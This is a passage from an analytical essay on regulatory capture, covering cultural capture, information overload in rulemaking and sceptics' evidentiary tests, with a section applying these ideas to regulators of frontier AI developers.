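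The official's idea of his own job matters too. An official who sees himself as a steward of efficient markets will find the bank's argument more appealing than one who sees himself as a defender of ordinary customers, even if both want customers to be better off. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person answered, and explained that he was from the bank's regulator.

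Regulators' sense of identity can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

### Status

People treat those they look up to more favourably and are more likely to copy them, even in matters unrelated to the source of their prestige. In an experiment by Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel, participants took a trivia quiz and the experimenters then labelled some of them "stars". The participants thought the stars had earned the label, but it was in effect random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Stars received higher offers than other players.

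Making someone a generous offer doesn't show that you believe what they say. A study of charitable giving by Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund is more relevant to belief because it measured imitation. Low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who gave first, and the reverse happened less often. But copying a donation is still quite different from accepting a claim about risk.

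In the meeting about the bank's model, status matters most when the official cannot follow the mathematics. Kwak describes a real choice of this kind. The international rules of the time treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was to let banks use statistical models that had little practical testing but were backed by famous economists. An official who cannot judge the models can often reasonably rely on the opinion of eminent economists. The danger is that he will agree with the bank partly because doing so makes him feel like the sort of person he wants to be, one who understands modern finance.

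### Relationships

People care what others think of them, especially others they see often. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti studied supermarket cashiers and found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared if the cashiers' shifts had little overlap. This is some of the better evidence that Kwak cites, because it comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. But the pressure made the cashiers work harder, so the study shows that familiar observers affect behaviour but not that they distort judgement. Edward Glaeser and colleagues had college students play a game in which one player sent money to another, who decided how much to send back. The amount sent back depended partly on how closely the two were connected socially.

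Suppose the official still has doubts about the bank's model after hearing the lawyer out. He will see her again next month, and their children go to the same school. Refusing permission would mean an unpleasant conversation with someone he likes, so he may decide his doubts are too minor to raise.

Consumer groups could exert the same pressure if they visited as often, but they rarely have the staff. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said the agency had held 475 meetings in five months and estimated that more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations.

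Officials can also use relationships to win sympathy. In 2009 the US Treasury invited the financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman to a meeting with officials, where the only material benefit, according to Kwak, was cookies. Waldman left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little".

### From experiments to regulators

None of the experiments Kwak describes tested regulators making regulatory decisions. Most measured how people share money or whether they cooperate, whereas regulators have to judge whether claims are true. Regulators must also give reasons for their decisions, which superiors and courts may review, and this could weaken the effects. But the effects could also be stronger in regulators, who may deal with the same firms for years, whereas the groups in many of these experiments had only just formed. The studies of Swiss platoons and supermarket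 cashiers suggest that the effects also occur outside the laboratory, but neither tested how people weigh evidence.

Experiments may be able to separate the motives behind regulatory policy, though Kwak doubts it. Researchers could give serving officials identical technical submissions, attribute them at random to a company, a university or a consumer group, and compare how many errors the officials find. This would test the effects of identity and status reasonably well. It would reveal little about the effects of relationships, which take years to form and are better studied through records of bank supervisors' actual decisions.

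### The bank regulator and the states

Kwak's main case is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the OCC proposed a rule that late fees counted as "interest". Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business because the state's rules were favourable. Twenty-five states supported Smiley in the Supreme Court, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported Citibank. In 1996 the court deferred to the OCC and ruled for the bank, though it acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the rule.

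In 2003 the OCC went further and proposed two rules to exempt national banks from more state laws and limit the states' power to supervise them. The rule on banking activities drew about 2,700 letters. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 83% were form letters from estate agents and others opposing the rule. It also analysed 373 individually written letters, of which 85% opposed the rule and 10% supported it. Many of the writers feared that consumers would lose protection against predatory lending. The OCC clarified parts of the rule, including its standard against predatory lending, but kept the central provision that federal law overrides state law.

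The letters do not show that the OCC was wrong. Agencies do not decide legal questions by counting letters, and the other proposal drew only 55 comments, many of them supportive, according to the OCC. Hawke (2004), the head of the agency, told a Senate committee that the rule on state laws merely codified court decisions and earlier interpretations. The OCC's dealings with the states are perhaps more telling than the letters. Its officials told the GAO that further discussion with the states would not have raised any issue new to the agency. They may have been right, but officials who had stopped listening would probably think the same. The GAO could not establish how far the OCC had consulted the states, because it found no records of what they had discussed.

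Cultural capture is one of several explanations that fit these facts. The OCC's lawyers may simply have read the statute that way, as Kwak concedes is possible in the Smiley case. Officials may have had respectable reasons to believe that credit would be cheaper if banks did not have to comply with fifty sets of fee rules. In a brief against a related OCC rule, the consumer group Public Citizen pointed to the agency's "self-interest". The OCC gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, so it gains when banks choose a national charter over a state one.

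### Persuasion, ideology and proof

One way to tell cultural capture from honest persuasion is to ask whether the official would have accepted the same argument from a stranger or a critic of the industry. If he accepted it because of who made it, he may have been culturally captured, although trusting a particular source is sometimes sensible. As in the cheap-talk model, whether trust is sensible depends on how biased the source is, and an official who likes and admires the firm's people is likely to underestimate their bias.

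Ideology is harder to separate from cultural capture. Kwak notes that presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who had favoured deregulation long before they came to Washington, so their contact with banks in office cannot explain their views. In a 2012 speech published by the Bank of England, the speaker complained that some British supervisors had come to see banks as "clients", and called this cognitive capture or, in plain language, "brainwashing". But the speaker blamed beliefs about efficient markets that had spread through the whole political system. If nearly everyone in politics held those beliefs, supervisors could have picked them up without any contact with bankers.

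It is also unclear whether cultural capture meets Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent and action by the industry. Karthik Ramanna, in ProMarket (2021), describes it as socialisation that the industry brings about on purpose. Kwak, however, said in an interview with ProMarket that cultural capture is better understood as an outcome than as a strategy, and his chapter accepts that it is not always capture in the strict sense.

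Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a person's belief always has several possible explanations. The SSRC, a US social science research organisation, adds that both culture and capture are hard to measure. Kwak argues that a government which ignores cultural capture because of these difficulties will protect its regulators only against bribery and similar forms of influence. This is a good argument for inexpensive precautions, such as appointing a devil's advocate inside an agency, but it does not justify calling any particular decision captured.

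Comparing agencies may be more useful than arguing about single decisions. If Kwak is right, agencies should favour an industry more when their staff move into it more often and earn much less than the people they deal with. Jan Broulík, in ProMarket, looked for these conditions among officials who enforce competition law. He traced the next jobs of 73 officials who left the relevant bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission between 2014 and April 2020. Of these, 52 went into private practice, where most clients are large companies. A partner at a top law firm earns about ten times as much as the commission's chair. Broulík judged the risk of cultural capture to be lower in the EU, where few private practitioners move into public office and the difference in status is smaller. However, he did not measure the effect of cultural capture on decisions.

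### AI officials and AI developers

In the ProMarket interview, Kwak said cultural capture is likely in technology because people see the industry as the future and the subject is very technical. Both reasons apply to frontier AI, and they mainly concern status. An official who cannot evaluate a developer's safety tests may rely on the developer's reputation for brilliance. Kwak also expects cultural capture to be weaker where a strong interest group opposes the industry, as telecom companies opposed technology firms over rules for internet traffic.

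There is less evidence that identity and relationships sway AI regulators, although some experts interviewed about AI policy have reported cultural capture. Kwak expects it where officials resemble the industry's representatives and have many social connections with them. Most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, so they may feel more comfortable with a developer's engineers than with a consumer group. The British and American testing bodies began under voluntary agreements, which gave their staff a reason to stay on good terms with developers. But that reason is partly practical, because a developer can end a voluntary agreement if it is unhappy with it.

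Technical expertise may therefore make officials identify more closely with developers, but it also lets them check a safety claim themselves instead of relying on the developer's reputation.

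## The overload view: volume and complexity decide what regulators can weigh

An official who can check a company's claims still needs time to do it. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American law lets companies use up that time. She uses the term "information capture" for the control companies gain by overloading regulators and critics.

Information capture does not require officials to change their outlook. An official can distrust the industry, make sound judgments on every issue she reaches, and still concede many others because she has no time to contest them. Limited time is also a problem for the economists' disclosure models, in which regulators infer a bad test result from a firm's silence. A firm could instead disclose the result deep in a long report that nobody has time to read.

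### How the excess builds up

A US federal agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Courts have interpreted "consider" to mean answering every significant comment. The agency cannot limit how long or how technical the comments are. Wagner points out that appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and even font size of lawyers' briefs.

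An agency may lose in court if it leaves something out of its explanation of a rule. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a Food and Drug Administration rule about whitefish, partly because the agency had not answered an important technical comment. Agencies face no similar penalty for writing too much. The law requires them to give a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because the statement was too long or too hard to follow.

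Companies have similar incentives. They can usually challenge a rule in court only on grounds they raised in some detail during the comment period, so their lawyers tell them to raise every plausible objection and attach the evidence. Companies lose little by sending too much, because the agency has to sort through it.

Public-interest groups also have to read the material before they can tell whether it matters to them. As the issues become more technical, the reading takes longer and the benefits become harder to explain to donors. Some groups drop out, occasionally halfway through. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were wrong or trivial, and nearly all the threats to sue come from the industry. Conceding small points to the industry becomes the quickest way to finish the rule.

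Wagner thinks agencies make this worse by writing long, defensive rules, which can exhaust opponents and perhaps judges. She concedes that most courts defer to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on technical questions. But an agency cannot predict which judges it will get, so it prepares for the strictest. Her argument therefore depends more on agencies' fear of strict review than on how courts usually rule.

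According to Wagner, this can happen even when no company is trying to overwhelm regulators. Carpenter and Moss would not call such a case capture, because their definition requires intent, but the public may be no better off than if the overload were deliberate.

### The storage tanks

Wagner's main example is a 1994 EPA rule that limits toxic emissions from industrial storage tanks, among other sources. Companies have to keep the tanks sealed, and an employee has to look at the seals once a year. A company that finds a leak has 45 days to repair it and can grant itself two 30-day extensions. Companies keep the inspection records on site and do not file them with any regulator. Wagner suggests that the EPA could have required gas detectors, or at least more frequent inspections, since looking at a seal costs very little.

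The proposed rule was 187 pages long. Twenty-two companies and industry associations took part in the discussion of the tanks, compared with two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. Across the whole rule, the EPA had to address more than a hundred disputed issues. The final text and its explanation came to over 195,000 words, about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

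The EPA never explained why it had made the inspections so lenient, and its final text gives no sign that anyone objected. Wagner infers that the few critics could not keep up with so many issues, or that the agency gave way on inspections to win the industry's cooperation elsewhere. Both are plausible guesses, but the EPA's engineers may also have thought that an annual inspection was enough.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

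In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for the same pattern in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, nearly all of those the agency issued between 1994 and 2009. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting job offers, gifts and cosy relationships, so any tilt toward industry would more likely come from the rulemaking process.

The imbalance was greatest before the public had seen a proposal. At this stage, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with the EPA, such as meetings, calls and letters, according to the agency's files. State regulators had 9 and public-interest groups had 0.7. The EPA's formal requests for information produced another 86 written communications per rule. After proposals were published, industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81% of the total, and public-interest groups filed 2.4.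 Industry commented on every rule and public-interest groups on fewer than half.

Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Most of these changes (83%) weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56). The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

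The counts of contacts are more reliable than the figures on changes. The law students who classified the changes often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.36 on one measure. Wagner and colleagues could not separate large changes from small ones. They also say the EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to be bargained down, in which case the weakening would mean much less.

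It is also unclear whether overload caused the imbalance. All 90 rules were highly technical, so the study cannot show whether industry dominates less when rules are simple. Officials dealt with the industry often, so Kwak's account of relationships would predict a similar pattern. The agency also needed facts that only the industry had. One EPA official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that officials who worked from textbooks alone would end up "writing rules that are ridiculous".

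Public-interest groups strongly influenced when the EPA issued the rules, but not what was in them. Wagner's earlier article argues that the groups' lawsuits over missed deadlines may have backfired, because an agency short of time has more reason to accept the industry's objections.

### Why complexity favours deference

Complexity can help an industry even if nobody overwhelms the agency with documents. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models an agency that finds it very hard to build its own expertise. The firm has the knowledge, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty finds that as policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

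The earlier cheap-talk example, though not McCarty's own model, helps show why. Letting the firm choose the rule beat picking the middle of the 0-to-1 scale as long as the firm's bias was below about 0.29. Suppose a more complex technology doubles the regulator's uncertainty, so that the right rule could lie anywhere from 0 to 2. Picking the middle now produces much larger errors, so letting the firm choose is better until its bias reaches about 0.58. The regulator accepts twice as much bias only because it is more uncertain. It could hire experts to find the right rule, but that is worthwhile only if they cost less than the errors they would prevent, and complexity tends to raise their cost.

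McCarty also finds that when the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes. A tougher agency may therefore learn less. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models the opposite effect, in which an agency's policy preferences lead an outside party to produce better information than it would for a political leader. Both results are theoretical, and it would take empirical work to show which applies to a given industry.

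McCarty's argument bears on the common practice of giving regulators more staff and powers after they fail. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2014) recounts that after the 2007 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while their opponents wanted minimal government intervention. Congress took a middle course, leaving the industry's basic structure alone and strengthening its regulators. If McCarty's model is right, this approach relies on agencies to build expertise where it is hardest to build.

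### Do comments change rules?

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied forty rules, ten from each of four agencies. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses submitted more than 57% of the comments and public-interest groups submitted 6%. Industry's share was higher in the air-pollution study, at 81%. Wagner's theory would predict a higher share for very technical rules, but the two sets of rules also differ in other ways.

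*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on whether filing most of the comments brings influence. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, but later work with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that it did. The later work also found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. But mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly the same letter, have little measurable effect. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which a regulated firm is often best placed to supply.

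Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which Tran and colleagues also describe, challenges Wagner most directly. When an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule stayed the same roughly two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

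Love's finding supports Wagner's claim that agencies write defensively, but it counts against the idea that they generally give in to whatever they are forced to answer. It doesn't rule out influence. About a third of the citations came with a change, and a company that helped shape the proposal would have less to ask for by the time comments opened. Answering a comment also takes staff time, even when the agency rejects it.

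### The evidence from AI

Tran and colleagues carried out the most direct test of the overload view for AI. If firms used comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, business comments should contain more of it than other comments do. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. After removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

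| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses cited sources less often than every other group except individuals, and they cited mostly websites. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may leave the legal argument to their trade associations, so counting firms alone understates what industry submits.

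The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this pattern. They found no reliable difference. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounted for 55% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In a comparison that Tran and colleagues treat as exploratory, 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own organisations had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society organisations and 39% for universities.

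These results are good evidence against a simple version of information capture, in which AI companies overwhelm officials with cited studies. They are much weaker evidence about volume, which is central to Wagner's theory. The researchers held length constant, which removes any advantage that firms gain by writing more. They also dropped every attachment after the first, and a company would probably put its bulkiest material in those later attachments.

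The number of citations is also a poor measure of how hard a comment is to check. An official can look up a published paper, but may be unable to verify a company's uncited statement about how its own model behaves without the company's data. A comment with few sources may therefore leave the official more dependent on the company than one with many.

The AI dockets may also come too early for Wagner's process to have started. Many of them have not led to a rule, and an agency that only asks for information has no detailed text to defend in court. So far the other groups have not dropped out. Businesses, not counting trade associations, filed 709 of the 2,664 comments (about 27%). But Tran and colleagues classified organisations by what they do, not by who funds them, so some of the other commenters may be less independent than they look.

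Tran and colleagues did not measure private meetings or the effect of comments on later rules. Leaving out private meetings could matter a great deal, since the EPA's informal contacts with industry before a proposal outnumbered all later formal comments by about two to one. AI companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony at congressional hearings.

Since Wagner wrote in 2010, software has greatly reduced the work of reading submissions. Tran and colleagues' software extracted more than 26,000 citations from comments that would have taken people months to go through, and an agency or a small charity could use similar tools to find the few points that matter in a very long submission. But the same technology also makes long submissions easier to write, including huge volumes of documents sent in response to a regulator's legal demands.

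## The sceptics' view: influence is not capture until it is proved

Officials may side with an industry because they have absorbed its outlook, because they lacked time to check its claims, or because the industry was right. Sceptics want evidence that distinguishes between these explanations before anyone calls it capture. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual allegation to a murder case in which neighbours saw the victim quarrel bitterly with his son a few days earlier, which is reason to question the son but not enough to convict him.

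### Innocent explanations

Researchers have often found that an agency's decisions match the industry's wishes. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that few of them have ruled out other explanations. The agency may be following elected politicians, it may have sound reasons to treat some firms differently, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. An aircraft maker loses orders when its planes crash, for instance, so it shares much of passengers' interest in safety.

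Regulators also learn by cooperating with firms. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties can help them avoid rules with unintended consequences, and that it is an empirical question whether such ties serve the public. Thaw (2014), in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture*, describes a healthcare cybersecurity case in which regulators used private expertise for purely public goals. Thaw calls this capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it would be good regulation.

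Carpenter and Moss trace much of the over-diagnosis to Stigler, who advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who benefited. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reasoned this way about American workplace limits on cotton dust. Large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he presumed this was because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have survived because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support. Every regulation benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will always find some.

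Some famous cases of capture have looked weaker on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which suited stations that feared new competitors. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose the frequencies they used. The broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

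The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is a harder case for sceptics because some of its officials took bribes and lavish gifts. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach also describes, found broad public support for the agency's emphasis on energy production, so the agency might have put production first even if all its staff had been honest.

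People who allege capture may also have an interest in doing so. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Even when all the groups had the same definition of capture, those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. They may simply have resented losing, but the finding isn't conclusive, because groups would also lose and complain if an industry really had captured a rule. Wallach worries that the accusation ends debate, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of the industry and the accuser no longer has to show why the policy is bad.

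### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must provide a model of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry, and show that the industry's intent and action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Wagner's example of the storage tanks, which companies had to inspect only once a year, shows how demanding this test is.

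A critic might claim that inspections should become more frequent as long as the harm they prevent exceeds their cost. This is a usable model of the public interest because evidence could count against it or the conclusion drawn from it. If monthly inspections caught hardly any extra leaks, the critic would have to give up the complaint that inspections are too infrequent. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible sources for such a model, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That is practical, but it fails if the industry shaped the statute. Legislatures passed the truck weight limits that Stigler studied as a case of industry influence.

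The critic then has to show that the EPA would have required more inspections without the lobbying. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that nobody can observe influence the way they can observe lobbying, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the lobbying. An early EPA draft that required monthly inspections would help the critic's case a good deal. Even then, the weaker rule may be the better one, because the public also gains when an industry persuades a regulator to drop requirements whose costs far exceed their benefits.

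Finally, the critic needs evidence that companies pushed for the annual inspection and that the EPA gave way. A motive is not enough, since nearly every firm has reason to want weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss also write that the industry must act "knowingly", which on a strict reading excludes companies that believe their proposal is good for everyone.

Wagner's evidence on the tanks is a lenient rule that the EPA never explained, so it falls well short of proving capture, as does nearly all other evidence. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find the proof of the industry's part "elusive".

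### Weak and strong capture

People who allege capture often demand that the agency or the rule be abolished. Carpenter and Moss resist this by distinguishing weak capture from strong. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of regulation without eliminating it, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or an entirely new regime.

Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* defines strong capture with a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the value lost through capture. A regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η, a cutoff that can be zero. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η, so the dividing line is C = B − K − η.

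Suppose a rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million, and capture counts as strong when the net benefit falls below zero. If the industry's influence destroys $15 million of value, the public still gains $25 million and the capture is weak. If it destroys $50 million, the public loses $10 million and the capture is strong. The result depends on the rule's original value as well as the industry's power, so the same $15 million loss would be strong capture if the rule had been worth only $10 million.

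Repeal also makes little sense as a remedy when the industry's aim was to weaken the rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they believe it is now more common than the older kind, in which firms used regulation to keep out competitors. Scrapping a weak safety rule would give the industry more of what it wanted, so where corrosive capture is strong, they suggest replacing the regime instead.

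Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture quite rare. They base this on case studies, mostly of American agencies, and nobody has measured C across a range of regulators. The two benchmarks for strong capture can also conflict. A rule may be better than no rule but much worse than a complete replacement, so its critics and defenders can each cite the definition.

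### An honest regulator that favours familiar firms

Large drug companies tend to get faster approvals from the FDA than small ones, which looks like favouritism. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to see whether this could happen at an agency that no firm had influenced. The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for keeping patients safe. As trial results come in, it revises its estimate of a drug's danger and decides when to approve. Waiting brings more information, but patients press for the drug. Approval is effectively final, because a recall would not repair the agency's reputation.

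A firm that has submitted many drugs has an advantage because the regulator already knows roughly how safe its products are. In a simplified version of Carpenter's model, the regulator measures its uncertainty about a drug's danger as a variance and approves a drug that looks safe once the variance falls to 0.5. The variance starts at 2 for a drug from an unknown firm and at 1 for a drug from a familiar one, and each trial has a variance of 2. The inverses of the variances add up when the regulator combines evidence, so approval requires a total of 2, the inverse of 0.5. The unknown firm reaches that total after three trials (1/2 + 3 × 1/2) and the familiar firm after two (1 + 2 × 1/2). In the full model, a familiar firm can get its drug approved sooner even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

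The first drug for a disease also has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the agency once they have a treatment that works. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 40% of them, approving it satisfies 40,000 people. A better drug that cures 50% has only 60,000 patients left to help, so approving it satisfies 30,000, and the regulator is under less pressure to approve it quickly. The full model also allows for drugs still in development. Large firms benefit most if they reach new markets first.

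An outsider could not tell this regulator from a captured one by approval times alone, but could with other evidence. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare firms with equal numbers of past submissions, and the advantage of early drugs should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, are organised. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, examined 766 drugs and attributed the large firms' advantage mainly to familiarity and early entry. A later paper, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), shows that capture can also produce an advantage for early entrants.

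Kwak would also expect familiar firms to do better, but because officials trust people they know. The accounts differ on what kind of familiarity should matter. A regulator can learn about a firm's products from a long record of submissions, but not from having children at the same school as the firm's lawyer. If officials are easier on firms they know only socially, Carpenter's model can't explain it.

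### When nobody intends it

Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent only on the industry's part, so a sincere official can still be captured. They accept that cultural capture can qualify if firms set out to shape how officials think, for the firms' benefit and at the public's expense. But much of what Kwak and Buiter describe can happen without such a plan, so it would fail the test.

The public interest is also hard to identify in these cases. Kwak concedes that there were plausible arguments for deregulating finance at the time, and that a financial crisis does not by itself prove that the earlier policy was a bad bet. He finds some decisions much harder to defend, such as letting the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was, but most disputes are less clear-cut.

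Defenders of the cultural view can reply that a test that alleged cases of cognitive capture almost never pass will miss real ones. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may lead them to under-diagnose capture, and accept this because they think over-diagnosis is far more common. But if a test misses most real cases, failing it is only weak evidence that capture was absent. Suppose that cognitive capture decided 30 out of 100 disputed decisions, and that the test detects one in ten of these and never raises a false alarm. It would find 3. Of the 97 decisions that fail the test, 27 would still involve capture, or 28%, compared with 30% before the test.

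Precautions, and sometimes large reforms, need less proof than accusations do. Congress did not wait for conclusive proof about the Civil Aeronautics Board before ending its controls on competition, and Wallach notes a consensus that the public benefited from the change.

But a low standard of proof can also be unfair to honest officials. Wallach objects that Kwak treats officials' wish to be hard on banks as the result of reasoning, but their wish to be easy on banks as a symptom of capture. If agreeing with the industry counts as evidence of capture and nothing counts as evidence against it, an honest official cannot disprove the charge.

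### What each research design can establish

Counting how often an agency does what businesses ask cannot show whether it has been captured, because businesses may have made better arguments. Wallach makes this objection to an earlier study by Yackee, which inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation from businesses' heavy participation and consistent success.

Researchers can instead compare an agency's decisions before and after a change. Suppose approvals rise from 60% to 75% after an industry starts a lobbying campaign, and from 60% to 70% at a similar agency that it did not lobby. The campaign may account for the extra 5 percentage points, provided the two agencies' approval rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer used changes in political leadership to study mine safety, and according to Moss and Carpenter they found that political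 appointees affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence. Researchers who compared enforcement before and after a change without accounting for elections could easily have attributed the whole effect to the mining companies.

Rotating officials gives a more direct test of familiarity. If an agency moves bank supervisors on a fixed schedule, researchers can see whether reported faults at the same bank jump when a newcomer arrives. The schedule must be fixed because an agency that moved supervisors in response to trouble would produce the same pattern. Even if reported faults did jump, the old supervisor might have become lenient or might have learned which faults were harmless. To find out, researchers would have to check which of the faults the old supervisor passed over later caused losses.

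Text reuse is evidence about where a rule came from. Software can find passages that a final rule shares with a company's submission, and the match is stronger evidence if earlier drafts of the rule lack them. But the company and the agency may both have copied an older technical standard, or the official may have borrowed a sentence because it was well drafted. The method also misses the cases where a company persuades an agency to write no rule, which are the company's greatest successes.

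Interviews can uncover meetings and reasons that nobody wrote down. But they are bad at detecting cognitive capture, because an official who has adopted the industry's outlook will honestly say that the evidence was persuasive. Interviewing the losing side introduces the bias that Yackee found.

Tracing a decision through documents comes closest to satisfying the three-part test. Drafts, emails and minutes can show that staff favoured a strict rule, that a company objected in a private meeting, and that the next draft was weaker. The company's own papers may show what it intended. This method is slow, covers one decision at a time, and depends on records that may not exist, as the GAO found in the case of the bank regulator and the states. Documents also cannot show whether the weaker rule was worse for the public, which requires a separate argument about costs and benefits.

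### How far evidence should move us

Evidence that falls short of proof can still change how likely capture is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that an official is cognitively captured and a 0.7 probability that she is open to honest persuasion. She then agrees with the industry. A captured official would do so with probability 0.9, and an honest one with probability 0.6, because the industry is often right. The probability of capture becomes

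(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

Agreement has raised it by only 9 percentage points, which is the sceptics' case in miniature.

Now suppose that good contrary evidence comes to light and the official refuses to move. A captured official would refuse with probability 0.7 and an honest one with probability 0.2. The probability of capture becomes

(0.27 × 0.7) / (0.27 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2) = 0.189 / 0.273 ≈ 0.69.

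The refusal is stronger evidence of capture than the agreement because it is 3.5 times as likely under capture as under honest persuasion, whereas agreement is only 1.5 times as likely. If she had changed her mind instead, the probability of capture would have fallen to 0.19, so this kind of evidence can count against capture as well as for it.

Counting repeated agreements is not a sound way to get the same effect, because an official who honestly trusts markets would side with the industry each time for the same reason. The later agreements therefore add much less evidence than the first. Treating ten agreements as independent would wrongly raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.96. Ideology also weakens the second step. If honest officials with firm views would refuse to change their position half the time, the final probability is 0.47 instead of 0.69.

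The starting probability matters just as much, and nobody knows how common cognitive capture is. With the original figures for agreement and refusal, a sceptic who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.37, while someone who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.84.

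## Does closeness to firms change regulators' decisions?

Researchers could better estimate the starting probability in such a calculation if they could compare many officials' decisions about firms they were closer to with their decisions about firms they were less close to. A few teams have made similar comparisons for banks, patents and drug factories. They have learned a good deal about how the prospect of a job affects officials, but much less about whether contact with an industry changes what officials believe.

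### One bank, two supervisors

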